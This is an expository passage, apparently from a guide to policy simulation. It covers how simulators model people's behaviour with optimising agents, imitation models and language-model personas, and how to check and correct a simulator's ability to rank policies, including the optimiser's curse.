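The simulated workers in Zheng and colleagues' framework adapt to each policy instead of carrying old habits over to new taxes. Zheng and colleagues write that the framework therefore "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", but it still holds fixed the utility function, the workers' skills and a list of 50 possible actions, none of which is emigrating or working for cash. If a real tax would push people into such responses, the simulated value of that tax is too high.

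This error is typical of goal-seeking agents, which pursue a simple goal too well in a world that leaves out some of their options. The method requires the right goal but little behavioural data. Zheng and colleagues adjusted skills and labour costs until simulated incomes roughly matched those in the United States in 2018. They state that their conclusions are not meant for real use. They had also tested an earlier version on human players, as described in "Trying the policy on real people".

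*TaxAI* (Mi, Xia and colleagues, 2024) addressed two of the obvious weaknesses by simulating up to 10,000 households and calibrating the simulator to real data. Households decide how much to work and save, and the government can tax income, wealth and spending. Once again, the households learned to avoid tax. They differ in wealth and productivity, but all maximise the same formula for lifetime utility. Mi and colleagues model households rather than individuals to avoid differences in age, gender and personality, which may well affect how people respond to a tax. Simulating more households makes the economy more realistic, but it doesn't show whether real families behave like optimisers.

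### Models that imitate records

A company with millions of records of its customers may not need a theory of what they want, because it can train a model to do what they did. The simplest method is behavioural cloning. Each record pairs a situation s with the action a that a person took in it. Training adjusts the model π to maximise

Σ log π(a_i | s_i)

Behavioural cloning trains a model to maximise the log-likelihood of recorded actions, which is the sum, over all records, of the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action the person took. If 3% of shoppers who saw a certain page bought something, a well-trained clone will buy on that page 3% of the time. The clone can also learn habits that an economist might not think to include in a utility function.

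Small errors build up when a clone acts many times in a row. If it acts out of character in 1% of steps, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. This may put it in a situation that never occurred in the records, where its next action is more likely to be wrong.

Adversarial imitation, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, reduces this problem by training on whole sequences of behaviour. It uses two neural networks. The imitator acts in a simulated environment, while the discriminator learns to tell the imitator's sequences from real ones. The imitator's reward rises when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as a person's. Drifting into odd situations makes the imitator easier to detect, so it learns to avoid them or to recover as people do. Virtual Taobao, a simulated online shop described in a later section, trained its simulated customers this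 way. Training is harder with this method because each network has to learn while the other is changing, much like the workers and the planner in the AI Economist.

Neither method can supply evidence about policies that nobody has tried. Suppose a phone company gives a discount only to customers who ring to cancel. Half of these callers leave anyway, compared with 5% of other customers. If the records leave out the calls, a clone will learn that customers with discounts are ten times as likely to leave, and an optimiser will abolish the discount. Adding the calls to the records removes the false connection, but the clone still has no evidence of what callers do without the discount, because every caller in the records received it. The company could find out by withholding the discount from a few callers at random.

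Imitation therefore suits small changes within the range the records cover, such as choosing between two page layouts that the shop has already shown to similar customers. Outside that range, a clone still produces an answer, but its output doesn't indicate that the answer is a guess.

### Language models playing personas

A language model learns to predict text, much of which describes what people want and do. To simulate a person with one, a modeller writes a persona, such as "You are a 34-year-old nurse with two children, and you distrust the government." The modeller then describes the situation and the policy, and asks for an action or a set of probabilities in a format that a program can read. The modeller doesn't have to write a rule for each policy, because the model can respond to anything described in words.

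The persona can contain much more than a line of demographics. According to Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a report on the simulation industry, Stanford researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the interviews to a language model to build a "digital twin" of each person. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the Yale researcher Claudio Novelli describes an intermediate option, a synthetic population that matches the real one statistically without copying anyone in particular.

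A program lets personas interact by running them in rounds. In each round, it gives every persona a memory and some news of what the others have done, asks for an action, and adds the results to the shared world. Zhang and colleagues trace the approach to Generative Agents, a simulated village whose 25 inhabitants spread news and organised activities together. A later system, OASIS, scaled to a million agents.

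Simulated populations characteristically err by caricaturing people. Novelli describes an "average persona effect", in which language models imitate typical behaviour well but reproduce outliers badly. A population of typical students, for example, would have contained none of the infected party hosts at Illinois. Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that synthetic survey respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. Interviews do not fully solve the problem. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they are based on. The next section covers how to measure such errors.

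### PolicySim: optimising a platform's policy against personas

Researchers have begun to optimise policies against populations simulated by language models. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulates the users of a social media platform and trains the platform's policy on their reactions. The policy decides which posts to recommend to whom, or how widely each user's posts spread.

A language model builds each persona from a real account, using the user's posts and account data to infer a likely occupation or role, interests, writing style and habits of interaction. In each round, a simulated user can post, share, reply, like, dislike, follow, unfollow or do nothing. Simulated users recall earlier posts that resemble the current one, and their memories fade with time.

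Huang and colleagues also trained the language model on users' real actions (behavioural cloning). They then trained it to prefer each real action over alternatives that the untrained model had produced. The trained model chose the same kind of action as the real user about 66% of the time, compared with 61% for the same model without this training and 36% for random choice.

The platform's policy is a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that chooses among options using information about each one. For recommendations, an option is one user paired with one post. A neural network predicts the reward of showing the user that post. A second network estimates how much the first may have underestimated the reward, which leads the policy to try pairings it has little data on. After each round, both networks learn from the simulated user's reaction.

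One objective was to bring people with opposing views into contact without starting fights:

reward = (difference in stance / 2) × engagement × max(0, 1 − 4 × toxicity)

Stance runs from −1 to 1, so the first term equals 1 when the two users completely disagree. Engagement depends on the type of reaction. Toxicity runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0.1 cuts the reward by 40%, and a score of 0.25 or above reduces it to zero.

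In a simulated debate about anti-abortion legislation, the trained policy raised the share of interactions between opposing camps from 4% to 56%, and average toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039. A standard bandit method reached 50%, but toxicity rose to 0.063. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues had 20% of users post a false claim. Controlling how widely posts spread lowered the misinformation ratio from 40% to 24%.

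All of these values are simulated, because the simulated users who trained the policy also scored it. There are reasons to expect a worse result from real users. A 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite, found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation. The personas are also likely to argue more politely than people do, since the models behind them are trained to be helpful assistants. If they do, that politeness will raise the policy's score.

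The average simulated user's opinion also shifted from close to neutral (0.014) to clearly in favour of the legislation (0.376), although this was not part of the objective. A platform that adopted such a policy might shift its users' opinions on abortion as a side effect of encouraging conversation.

### Fitting personas to observed behaviour

Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh of the consultancy PwC tried to tie personas to a population's actual behaviour. They created ten personas to represent the United Arab Emirates during the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of them expatriates. Each prompt gave a persona's details, the date and the strictness of official restrictions on a scale of 0 to 100. The language model returned six probabilities for activities such as going to work, shopping and staying at home.

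These probabilities don't have the same units as real data on movement, so the framework averages them across the personas and converts each average with a straight line:

predicted change in movement = α × average probability + β

Koaik and colleagues chose α and β for each activity to fit Google's records of movement between April 2020 and March 2021. They then tested the predictions on dates from October 2021 onwards. This conversion reduced the average error from 78 points to 26. Using ten personas instead of one brought a smaller gain, reducing the error from 32 points to 26.

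The headline result is an average error 20.7% lower than that of gradient boosting, a standard statistical method. The separate results are less encouraging.

| Activity | Error of gradient boosting | Error of the personas |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.45 | 7.55 |
| Retail and recreation | 23.17 | 14.42 |
| Parks | 28.05 | 18.91 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.31 | 45.67 |
| Public transport | 38.72 | 52.55 |
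| Staying at home | 6.13 | 15.41 |

The personas did better than the statistical model for three activities and worse for the other three. Their overall lead comes entirely from workplaces, where the statistical model failed badly. Without workplaces, the personas' average error is 29.4, which is 18% higher than the statistical model's 24.9. Koaik and colleagues suggest that language models do well where people make decisions in response to a policy, and poorly where people follow a routine. That is plausible, but the test covered only ten dates in one country. The language model's training data also probably included information about the pandemic, so it may have covered dates that were not used for calibration.

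To see how behaviour would change with the restrictions, Koaik and colleagues asked the personas about one day in April 2020 at three levels of strictness. The share staying at home was 73% at level 60, 93% at the actual level of 90, and 95% at level 100. More personas stayed at home under stricter rules, as expected, but no data exist for the levels the government did not choose. Koaik and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore shows only that the responses are plausible.

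### Who uses simulated populations now

Companies have adopted language-model populations faster than researchers have validated them. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the start-up Simile reached a valuation of $2 billion in July 2026. The American pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's simulated people to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, and the consultancy Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront are also clients. Simile claims an accuracy of 85% to 99%, but it produced those figures itself.

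Its competitor Aaru builds populations more quickly from public and licensed data, and Huxiu lists McDonald's and the consultancy EY among Aaru's users. Aaru repeated a complex EY survey in one day and got closely matching results, but it wrongly predicted the outcome of the 2024 US presidential election. Matching an existing survey is easier than predicting how customers will respond to a new price or product.

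Singapore's government uses personas more cautiously. *Before It Goes Public*, published in September 2026 by the government's technology agency, GovTech Singapore, describes Echo, a tool that lets officials test draft announcements on personas built from transcripts of real focus groups. In a trial with an announcement of wage subsidies, a small-business owner persona objected to the cost and the paperwork, while a "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change once the three years of subsidies ended. GovTech treats such reactions as hypotheses to take to real focus groups, and warns officials not to read them as public opinion.

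Political campaigns are also interested in simulated populations. In Karpas's interview, Novelli accepts simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming but rejects them for decisions that a party cannot easily reverse, such as whether to join an alliance. Optimisation likewise needs a much more accurate population than brainstorming does. An official who reads a few reactions to one draft can dismiss a silly one, but a program that tests thousands of options and keeps the highest-scoring one cannot.

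### Choosing a behaviour model

Many simulators can sensibly combine methods. A campus simulator might copy class attendance from records, use a written rule for the course of an illness, and use personas to generate ways students might dodge isolation. The table gives a starting point for each part of the behaviour.

| Situation | Behaviour model to start with | Reason | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
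| Known incentives, such as a tax or a price | Agents that maximise a stated utility | They find new responses when the incentive changes | Which real options the simulator leaves out, such as hiding income |
| Rich logs, and a policy similar to past ones | Imitation of recorded behaviour | It captures habits that nobody would think to write down | Whether similar people faced different policies in the records |
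| A novel policy | Utility-maximising agents if incentives drive the response; otherwise written rules, with personas to suggest reactions | Past records contain no direct evidence of the response | Whether different behaviour models rank the policies in the same order |
| Little data | Hand-written rules with a range of values for each guess | Readers can see and vary every assumption | Which behaviours the rules leave out, and so set to zero |

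## Checking whether the simulator can rank policies

A planner choosing between policies needs to know how their results differ. A simulator can predict each result well and still get the differences wrong. As an example with invented figures, suppose a health service is choosing one of four letters to remind people to get vaccinated.

| Letter | Real uptake | Simulated uptake | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
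| A | 40% | 43% | +3 |
| B | 41% | 40% | −1 |
| C | 42% | 41% | −1 |
| D | 43% | 42% | −1 |

The simulator ranks letter A first when it is really the worst. No prediction is off by more than 3 points, which most people would call accurate, but each letter differs from the next by only 1 point.

Selection regret measures the loss from this mistake as the real value of the best available policy minus that of the policy the simulator ranks first, here 43 − 40 = 3 points. Choosing a letter at random would give an average regret of 1.5 points, so the health service would do better without this simulator.

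Rank correlation measures how well the simulated order agrees with the real one. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of policies and d is the gap between a policy's real rank and its simulated rank. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. Letter A is fourth in reality and first in the simulator, so its d is 3, and each of the others is out by 1. The squares add up to 12, which gives ρ = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2.

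Regret depends only on which policy the simulator ranks first, while rank correlation depends on the whole ranking. A simulator that swapped only letters A and B would have a rank correlation of 0.8 and no regret. Swapping only C and D would give the same rank correlation but a regret of 1 point. Regret is the better guide here because the planner will adopt only one letter.

An error that affects every policy equally does no harm, because it cancels when the planner compares two policies:

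simulated difference = real difference + (error for the first policy − error for the second)

A simulator that overstated uptake by 10 points for every letter would still rank the letters correctly. The Illinois simulator missed the autumn's total by thousands of cases but correctly ranked two tests a week above one. But if a simulator's errors can reach 3 points in either direction, the difference between two policies can be wrong by 6, so the right order is guaranteed only for policies more than 6 points apart.

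### Five checks

A modeller can test a simulator in five steps, each of which needs scarcer data than the one before:

1. Aggregate levels: compare average behaviour under the present policy with records.
2. Variation between people: compare the spread of behaviour, including the extremes.
3. Response to a known intervention: compare the simulated effect of a past policy change with the measured one.
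4. Response to a held-out intervention: do the same for a change that played no part in building or calibrating the simulator.
5. Ranking: simulate several interventions that people have tried, and calculate rank correlation and regret.

Many projects stop at the first or second step. In *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents*, Xia, Horian and colleagues (2026) scored their simulator on how well it reproduced individual survey answers from 1,068 Dutch tenants, such as how much they cared about a warmer home. Adding each tenant's likely worries about cost and disruption to the simulator improved the match. This test is useful, but it doesn't measure how tenants' decisions would change if a landlord offered different terms.

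### Matching averages and individuals

A simulated population can reproduce a group's behaviour while its members behave unlike people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a human experiment with language models in place of people. In the original, people in two networks of just over 600 places repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10 while the cooperator earned nothing, and two defectors earned nothing.

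Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine models, which produced very different levels of cooperation. The best match, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the human pattern of cooperation falling early and then levelling off. But its players varied less than people did. On a grid-shaped network, the share of rounds in which each player cooperated had a standard deviation of 0.069, compared with 0.170 among people. After defecting, simulated players on the grid also responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way to people. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with ones that chose at random brought the variation closer to the human level but did not correct this response.

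If a payment led some players to cooperate, its effect would depend partly on how their neighbours reacted. This simulator could therefore reproduce the history of the game and still be wrong about the payment's effect.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether more information about each person solves the problem. They created a digital twin of each person by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, finances, reasoning and other subjects. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The studies covered 164 outcomes and 1,784 people in total. The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale.

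| Source of the answer | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with all 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Persona with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers score. The extra information somewhat improved the correlation, which measures how well the model tells people apart, but it hardly brought the model's answers closer to people's own answers. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare with the error from surveying about ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

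Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. Twins stay too close to the underlying model's answers and rely on demographic stereotypes. They represent educated, well-off and politically moderate people better than others. They tend to view both people and technology favourably, and they know too much and reason too well. The last distortion would make any policy that depends on people reading the small print look better than it is, since the twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly.

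Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Peng and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 at its least random setting gave the best results overall, with a correlation of 0.232. The newer models they tested are now at least a year old.

### Why realistic answers can hide wrong effects

A team without experimental data might reasonably tune its simulator until ordinary behaviour looks right, and hope that it will also predict responses to policy. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this approach on an earlier experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries were randomly given one of 11 short interventions about climate change, or none. They had three language models predict each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies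 and effort on a task that led to tree planting.

The models' average error in predicting individual answers was only 7% larger than that of standard regressions fitted to human data. But their error in predicting the effects of the interventions was roughly 9 percentage points, compared with 4 for the regressions.

Tuning for realism often made estimates of intervention effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared prompts using only people who had received no intervention, as a team would have to do before a policy existed. Including the answers of six similar people in the prompt gave the most realistic responses with all three models, but it increased the error in estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For the tree-planting task, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8 points to 44. Another prompt, which told the model to reason from a person's values to their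 actions, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but a team selecting for realism would not reliably have chosen it.

Part of the explanation is that the simulated people were too consistent. Among real people, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with effort on the task. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the values prompt. In such a population, a campaign that changes minds will also appear to change behaviour. All three models were small and are now old, and Li and Ji leave open whether larger ones have the same fault.

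### Predicting the effects of known interventions

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues report the best-known favourable result in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans in each condition, and used the difference in answers between conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, equalling or beating human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for experiments whose results came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorisation alone cannot explain it.

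A poor result from an old model is weak evidence about a current one, because accuracy can improve greatly from one model to the next. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts.

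A high correlation does not mean that the predicted effects are the right size. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) re-examined 156 comparisons from the 70-experiment collection. Their equivalence test counted a prediction as a match if the 90% interval for its error lay entirely within a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed 58 times, but always predicting no effect would also have passed in 42 of those 58 cases.

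Because many real effects are small, a simulator can pass this test even if its simulated people ignore the policy completely. Suppose a policy has a measured effect of 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05. A forecast of zero passes whenever the measured effect plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin. Here that sum is about 0.13, so the forecast passes with any larger margin.

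The 84 comparisons on which the forecast of zero failed are more informative. GPT-4 passed 16 of them, whereas a simulator with the same random noise but no response to the interventions would have passed fewer than two on average. GPT-4 was therefore responding to the interventions, although most of its passes are not evidence of this.

GPT-4's main fault was exaggerating the size of effects. Its raw predictions had an average squared error only 10% lower than a forecast of zero. When Shao and colleagues multiplied the predictions by a common factor estimated from the other experiments, the error was 66% lower. Multiplying every effect in an experiment by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the correction would not have altered a choice based on effects alone. It would matter to a planner comparing a policy's benefits with its costs.

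Results on other sets of experiments are more mixed. *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a review by Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), describes how Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 156 published experiments with simulated participants. The simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. The share of effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42% when studies involved sensitive topics such as race and gender.

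*The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects in this line of work but only 47% of interactions. An interaction is a difference in an intervention's effect between groups or conditions. A policy that offers different things to different people depends on these differences.

Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built a system that predicted the outcomes of 276 of them. *The AI interviewer* reports that its accuracy was about 78%. Whether 78% is good depends on how accurate it would be to always guess the most common outcome.

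### Predicting interventions outside the training data

An intervention is a proper test of a simulator only if its results were not used to build the simulator. With hand-written rules or a structural model, the modeller can leave one policy's data out of the calibration, as Todd and Wolpin did with the Mexican subsidy. A language model's training data may include reports of the experiment, so its test cases need results that are unpublished or that appeared after training.

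Peng and colleagues found signs of such memory when they tested the default effect, people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. The digital twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a newly designed version. A team that had tested only the classic version would have wrongly concluded that its simulated people respond to defaults.

The most encouraging evidence on current models comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. Her latest sample covers 862 effects from 21 papers that appeared from May 2026 onwards.

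| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always zero | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. The models also gave an 80% prediction interval for each effect, and about 80% of these intervals contained the result. Forecasts with wider intervals tended to have larger errors, so a planner could tell which ones to trust less.

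These models forecast the effects directly, without simulating people. Their success shows that current models contain useful information about how people respond to interventions, but a simulated population built from the same model may not use that information well. Vivalt's method also provides a benchmark that requires little computation. If a simulator with thousands of personas is no more accurate than asking the same model one direct question, the personas add computation without improving accuracy.

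Shao and colleagues simulated people with a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. They recreated two experiments, one with 4,003 Americans and one with 3,361 people in 11 countries, that told participants how many others supported or believed in action on climate change. The simulated effects on intentions matched the human effects on three of four targets, but a forecast of no effect matched all four. The model did reproduce one pattern, that the message changed beliefs more among people who had underestimated others' support. But an index of beliefs about other people shifted by 0.065 standard deviations in the simulation, compared with 0.351 among real people.

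Shao and colleagues singled out that last comparison after seeing the data, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, a team cannot reuse one model's correction for another, because GPT-4 generally exaggerated effects while Sonnet 5.5 understated this one by a factor of five.

### Testing the ranking itself

A correlation across many experiments can make a simulator look better at ranking than it is. The 70 experiments mix strong and weak interventions on different subjects. A model could score well by recognising that a vivid story changes opinions more than a single statistic, without being able to tell which of two similar stories works better. Policy design usually involves choosing between similar options.

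The most suitable data come from megastudies, which *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines as very large field experiments that test many treatments at once, in one sample and with one objectively measured outcome. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* describes an earlier megastudy that assigned 61,293 members of a fitness chain each to one of 53 programmes to encourage gym visits. To use such a study as a test, a modeller simulates every programme without looking at the results, then calculates the rank correlation and the regret.

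Some evidence of this kind comes from an extension of the 70-experiment study to 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations were lower than the headline 0.85, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Even a megastudy ranks programmes imprecisely. If the gym members were split evenly, each programme had about 1,150 people. The standard error of the difference between two programmes would be √(2/1,150), or about 0.04 standard deviations, so the data could not reliably distinguish programmes whose effects differed by less than about 0.08 standard deviations. The programme with the best measured result probably also benefited from luck. A modeller can reduce this problem by using half of the participants to identify the best programme and the other half to measure its value.

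Hullman and colleagues warn that rankings from language models are coarser than they look. They cite simulations by Manning and colleagues that correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, but the two they got wrong were among the smaller ones. Sorting policies into groups, such as "probably good" and "probably poor", is safer than trusting the order within a group.

### Simulated customers

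Companies that build customer-service agents face the same problem, because they often test the agents on simulated customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this practice using τ-bench, a standard test in which an agent handles airline or shop requests from a customer played by a language model. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in its 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

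Their index of similarity to people averages six scores, each out of 100. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how customers share information, how they ask for or express clarity, and how they react when things go wrong. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that simulated and real customers give the agent.

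Each behaviour score averages several measures. For a simulator's value M and the human value H, the score on one measure is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48.

When Zhou and colleagues compared separate groups of people, the index was 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and stay polite when the agent made mistakes. Real customers typed three words or fewer in 29% of turns, compared with 1% for customers simulated by GPT-4o. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

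More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, except within the GPT family. Zhou and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. The simulators ranged from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, none as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

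The study doesn't show whether the simulator ranks agents correctly, because people tried only one agent. The inflation in success rate is unlikely to be the same 14 points for every agent, so it could change the ranking. For example, skill at drawing information out of vague, impatient customers does little to raise an agent's score in a simulator that has no such customers, and developers who train an agent in that simulator may never teach it the skill. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents widely in simulation, repeating a smaller set of tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

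### What counts as validation

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of justifying the use of simulated people. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and real people behaved alike in one setting and assume that they will in another. In statistical calibration, they collect some human data in the setting of interest and use it to correct the simulator. Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploring ideas, but consider it inadequate for confirming an effect.

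The model could replace people altogether only if its training data contained none of the relevant experiments and its errors were unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing. For a planner, the second condition rules out errors that differ systematically between policies, as the errors for the four letters did.

High accuracy does not guarantee the second condition. Hullman and colleagues cite a model that labelled 90% of cases correctly. When researchers used its labels in a regression, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 40% of the time. To prove that the errors are harmless, a planner would need to know how people would respond to each policy, and would then have no need for the simulator.

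Calibration avoids having to assume this. One version, called prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

human average − λ × (simulated average for the same people − simulated average for a larger group)

Suppose 200 people receive letter A and 40% of them get vaccinated. The simulator predicts 50% for those 200 people and 53% for 10,000 others from the same population. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 40 − (50 − 53) = 43%. The simulator's prediction was 10 points too high for the 200 people, so the method subtracts 10 points from its prediction for the larger group. In practice, the analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and λ is near zero when the simulator is useless.

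The gains so far are modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) sets out when such methods improve precision and how to divide a budget between human participants and model predictions.

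Calibration also requires data from people who have experienced each policy. It can make the estimates from a trial of four letters more precise, but it cannot confirm which of 10,000 untested letters is best. The simulator can only help researchers choose which of those letters to test.

A planner can partly check the simulator by defining the set of candidate policies in advance, testing a random sample of them on people, and measuring the simulator's errors on that sample. Manning and Horton used this approach for economic games. It gives a fair estimate of average accuracy across the set, even if the model has memorised some cases. But the policy with the highest simulated score is not a random member of the set, and its error is likely to be larger than average, as the next section explains.

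### The validation report

A validation report should begin by listing the candidate policies, or the range the optimiser may search, and stating the smallest difference in results that would change the choice of policy. The team needs to set that difference before seeing any simulated results. The report should also give the exact model version and prompts, and say which data the team used for calibration and which it held back.

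The human data must be precise enough for the test. Shao and colleagues calculate that an equivalence test needs more than 136 people in each group for a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 540 for a margin of 0.1. They recommend stating next to every pass whether a forecast of zero would also have passed. Li and Ji recommend reporting results separately for each type of outcome and intervention, because a good average can hide large errors in predicting actual behaviour.

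| Check | What to report | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate levels | Average error for each outcome | None on its own, because a shared error may cancel; find the cause before going on |
| Variation between people | Spread in real and simulated behaviour, and how common the extremes are | The policy depends on a minority that the simulator lacks, such as infected party hosts |
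| Known intervention | Simulated and measured effects, with their uncertainty | The simulated effect has the wrong sign where the human evidence is clear |
| Held-out intervention | Squared error beside that of a zero forecast, the average past effect and a direct forecast by a language model | The simulator does no better than the best of these |
| Ranking | Rank correlation and regret, with their uncertainty | Regret is no lower than from a random choice, or is larger than the planner can accept |

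A team that stops here no longer uses the simulator to choose a policy, but can still use it to find ideas for a trial. That is also the right use when no human data exist for the last three checks.

If a team adjusts the simulator after it fails the held-out check, the intervention used in that check becomes part of the calibration, and the next check needs a new one.

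## How optimisation exploits errors in the simulator

A simulator that is right on average about a set of policies will usually be too optimistic about the one it ranks first. A high score can come from a good policy, a favourable error or both, so a planner who picks the highest score also selects for favourable errors. If the errors are modest, the forecast is too high but the choice is still good. If a few errors are very large, searching more policies can lead to a worse choice.

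### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and with ten options the highest averages 1.54.

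Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero.

Disappointment is smaller when the options differ in value, because the best one then tends to be chosen for its actual value. But it falls more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For options worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this figure from 0.22. Disappointment is also smaller when the estimates share an error, which cancels in the comparison.

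### What happens as the search grows

In a policy search, candidate policies differ both in their real value and in the simulator's error in estimating it. Suppose the real values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the simulator adds an independent error with the same distribution. This error comes from modelling people incorrectly, so rerunning the simulator does not reduce it.

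| Policies searched | Simulated value of the winner | Real value of the winner | Real value of the best policy available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Each simulated value is the sum of a real value and an independent error, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the simulated values have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 simulated values averages about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.55. Real value and error contribute equally to that score on average, because they have the same spread, so the winner's real value averages about 1.77.

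Searching 10,000 policies instead of 100 raises the real value of the chosen policy from 1.77 to 2.72. But the gap between its score and its real value widens by the same amount. Selection regret also rises, from about 0.7 to 1.1, because the best available policy improves more than the chosen one.

A planner can correct the forecast by shrinking each score towards the average:

expected real value = m + k × (score − m), where k = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

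Here m is the average real value of the candidates, σ_V² is the variance of their real values and σ_E² is the variance of the simulator's errors. The seller in Lucas's model used the same fraction to decide how much of a price rise to attribute to demand. When the two variances are equal, k is 0.5. The correction does not depend on how many policies the planner searched, because it applies to every score, not just the winner's.

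If k is the same for every policy, shrinking the scores leaves their order unchanged. But shrinking can change which policy ranks first when the simulator is less reliable for some policies than for others. Suppose m is 0 and σ_V² is 1. A familiar policy scores 3 with an error variance of 1, so its expected real value is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. An unfamiliar policy scores 4 with an error variance of 4, so its expected real value is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. The planner should choose the familiar policy.

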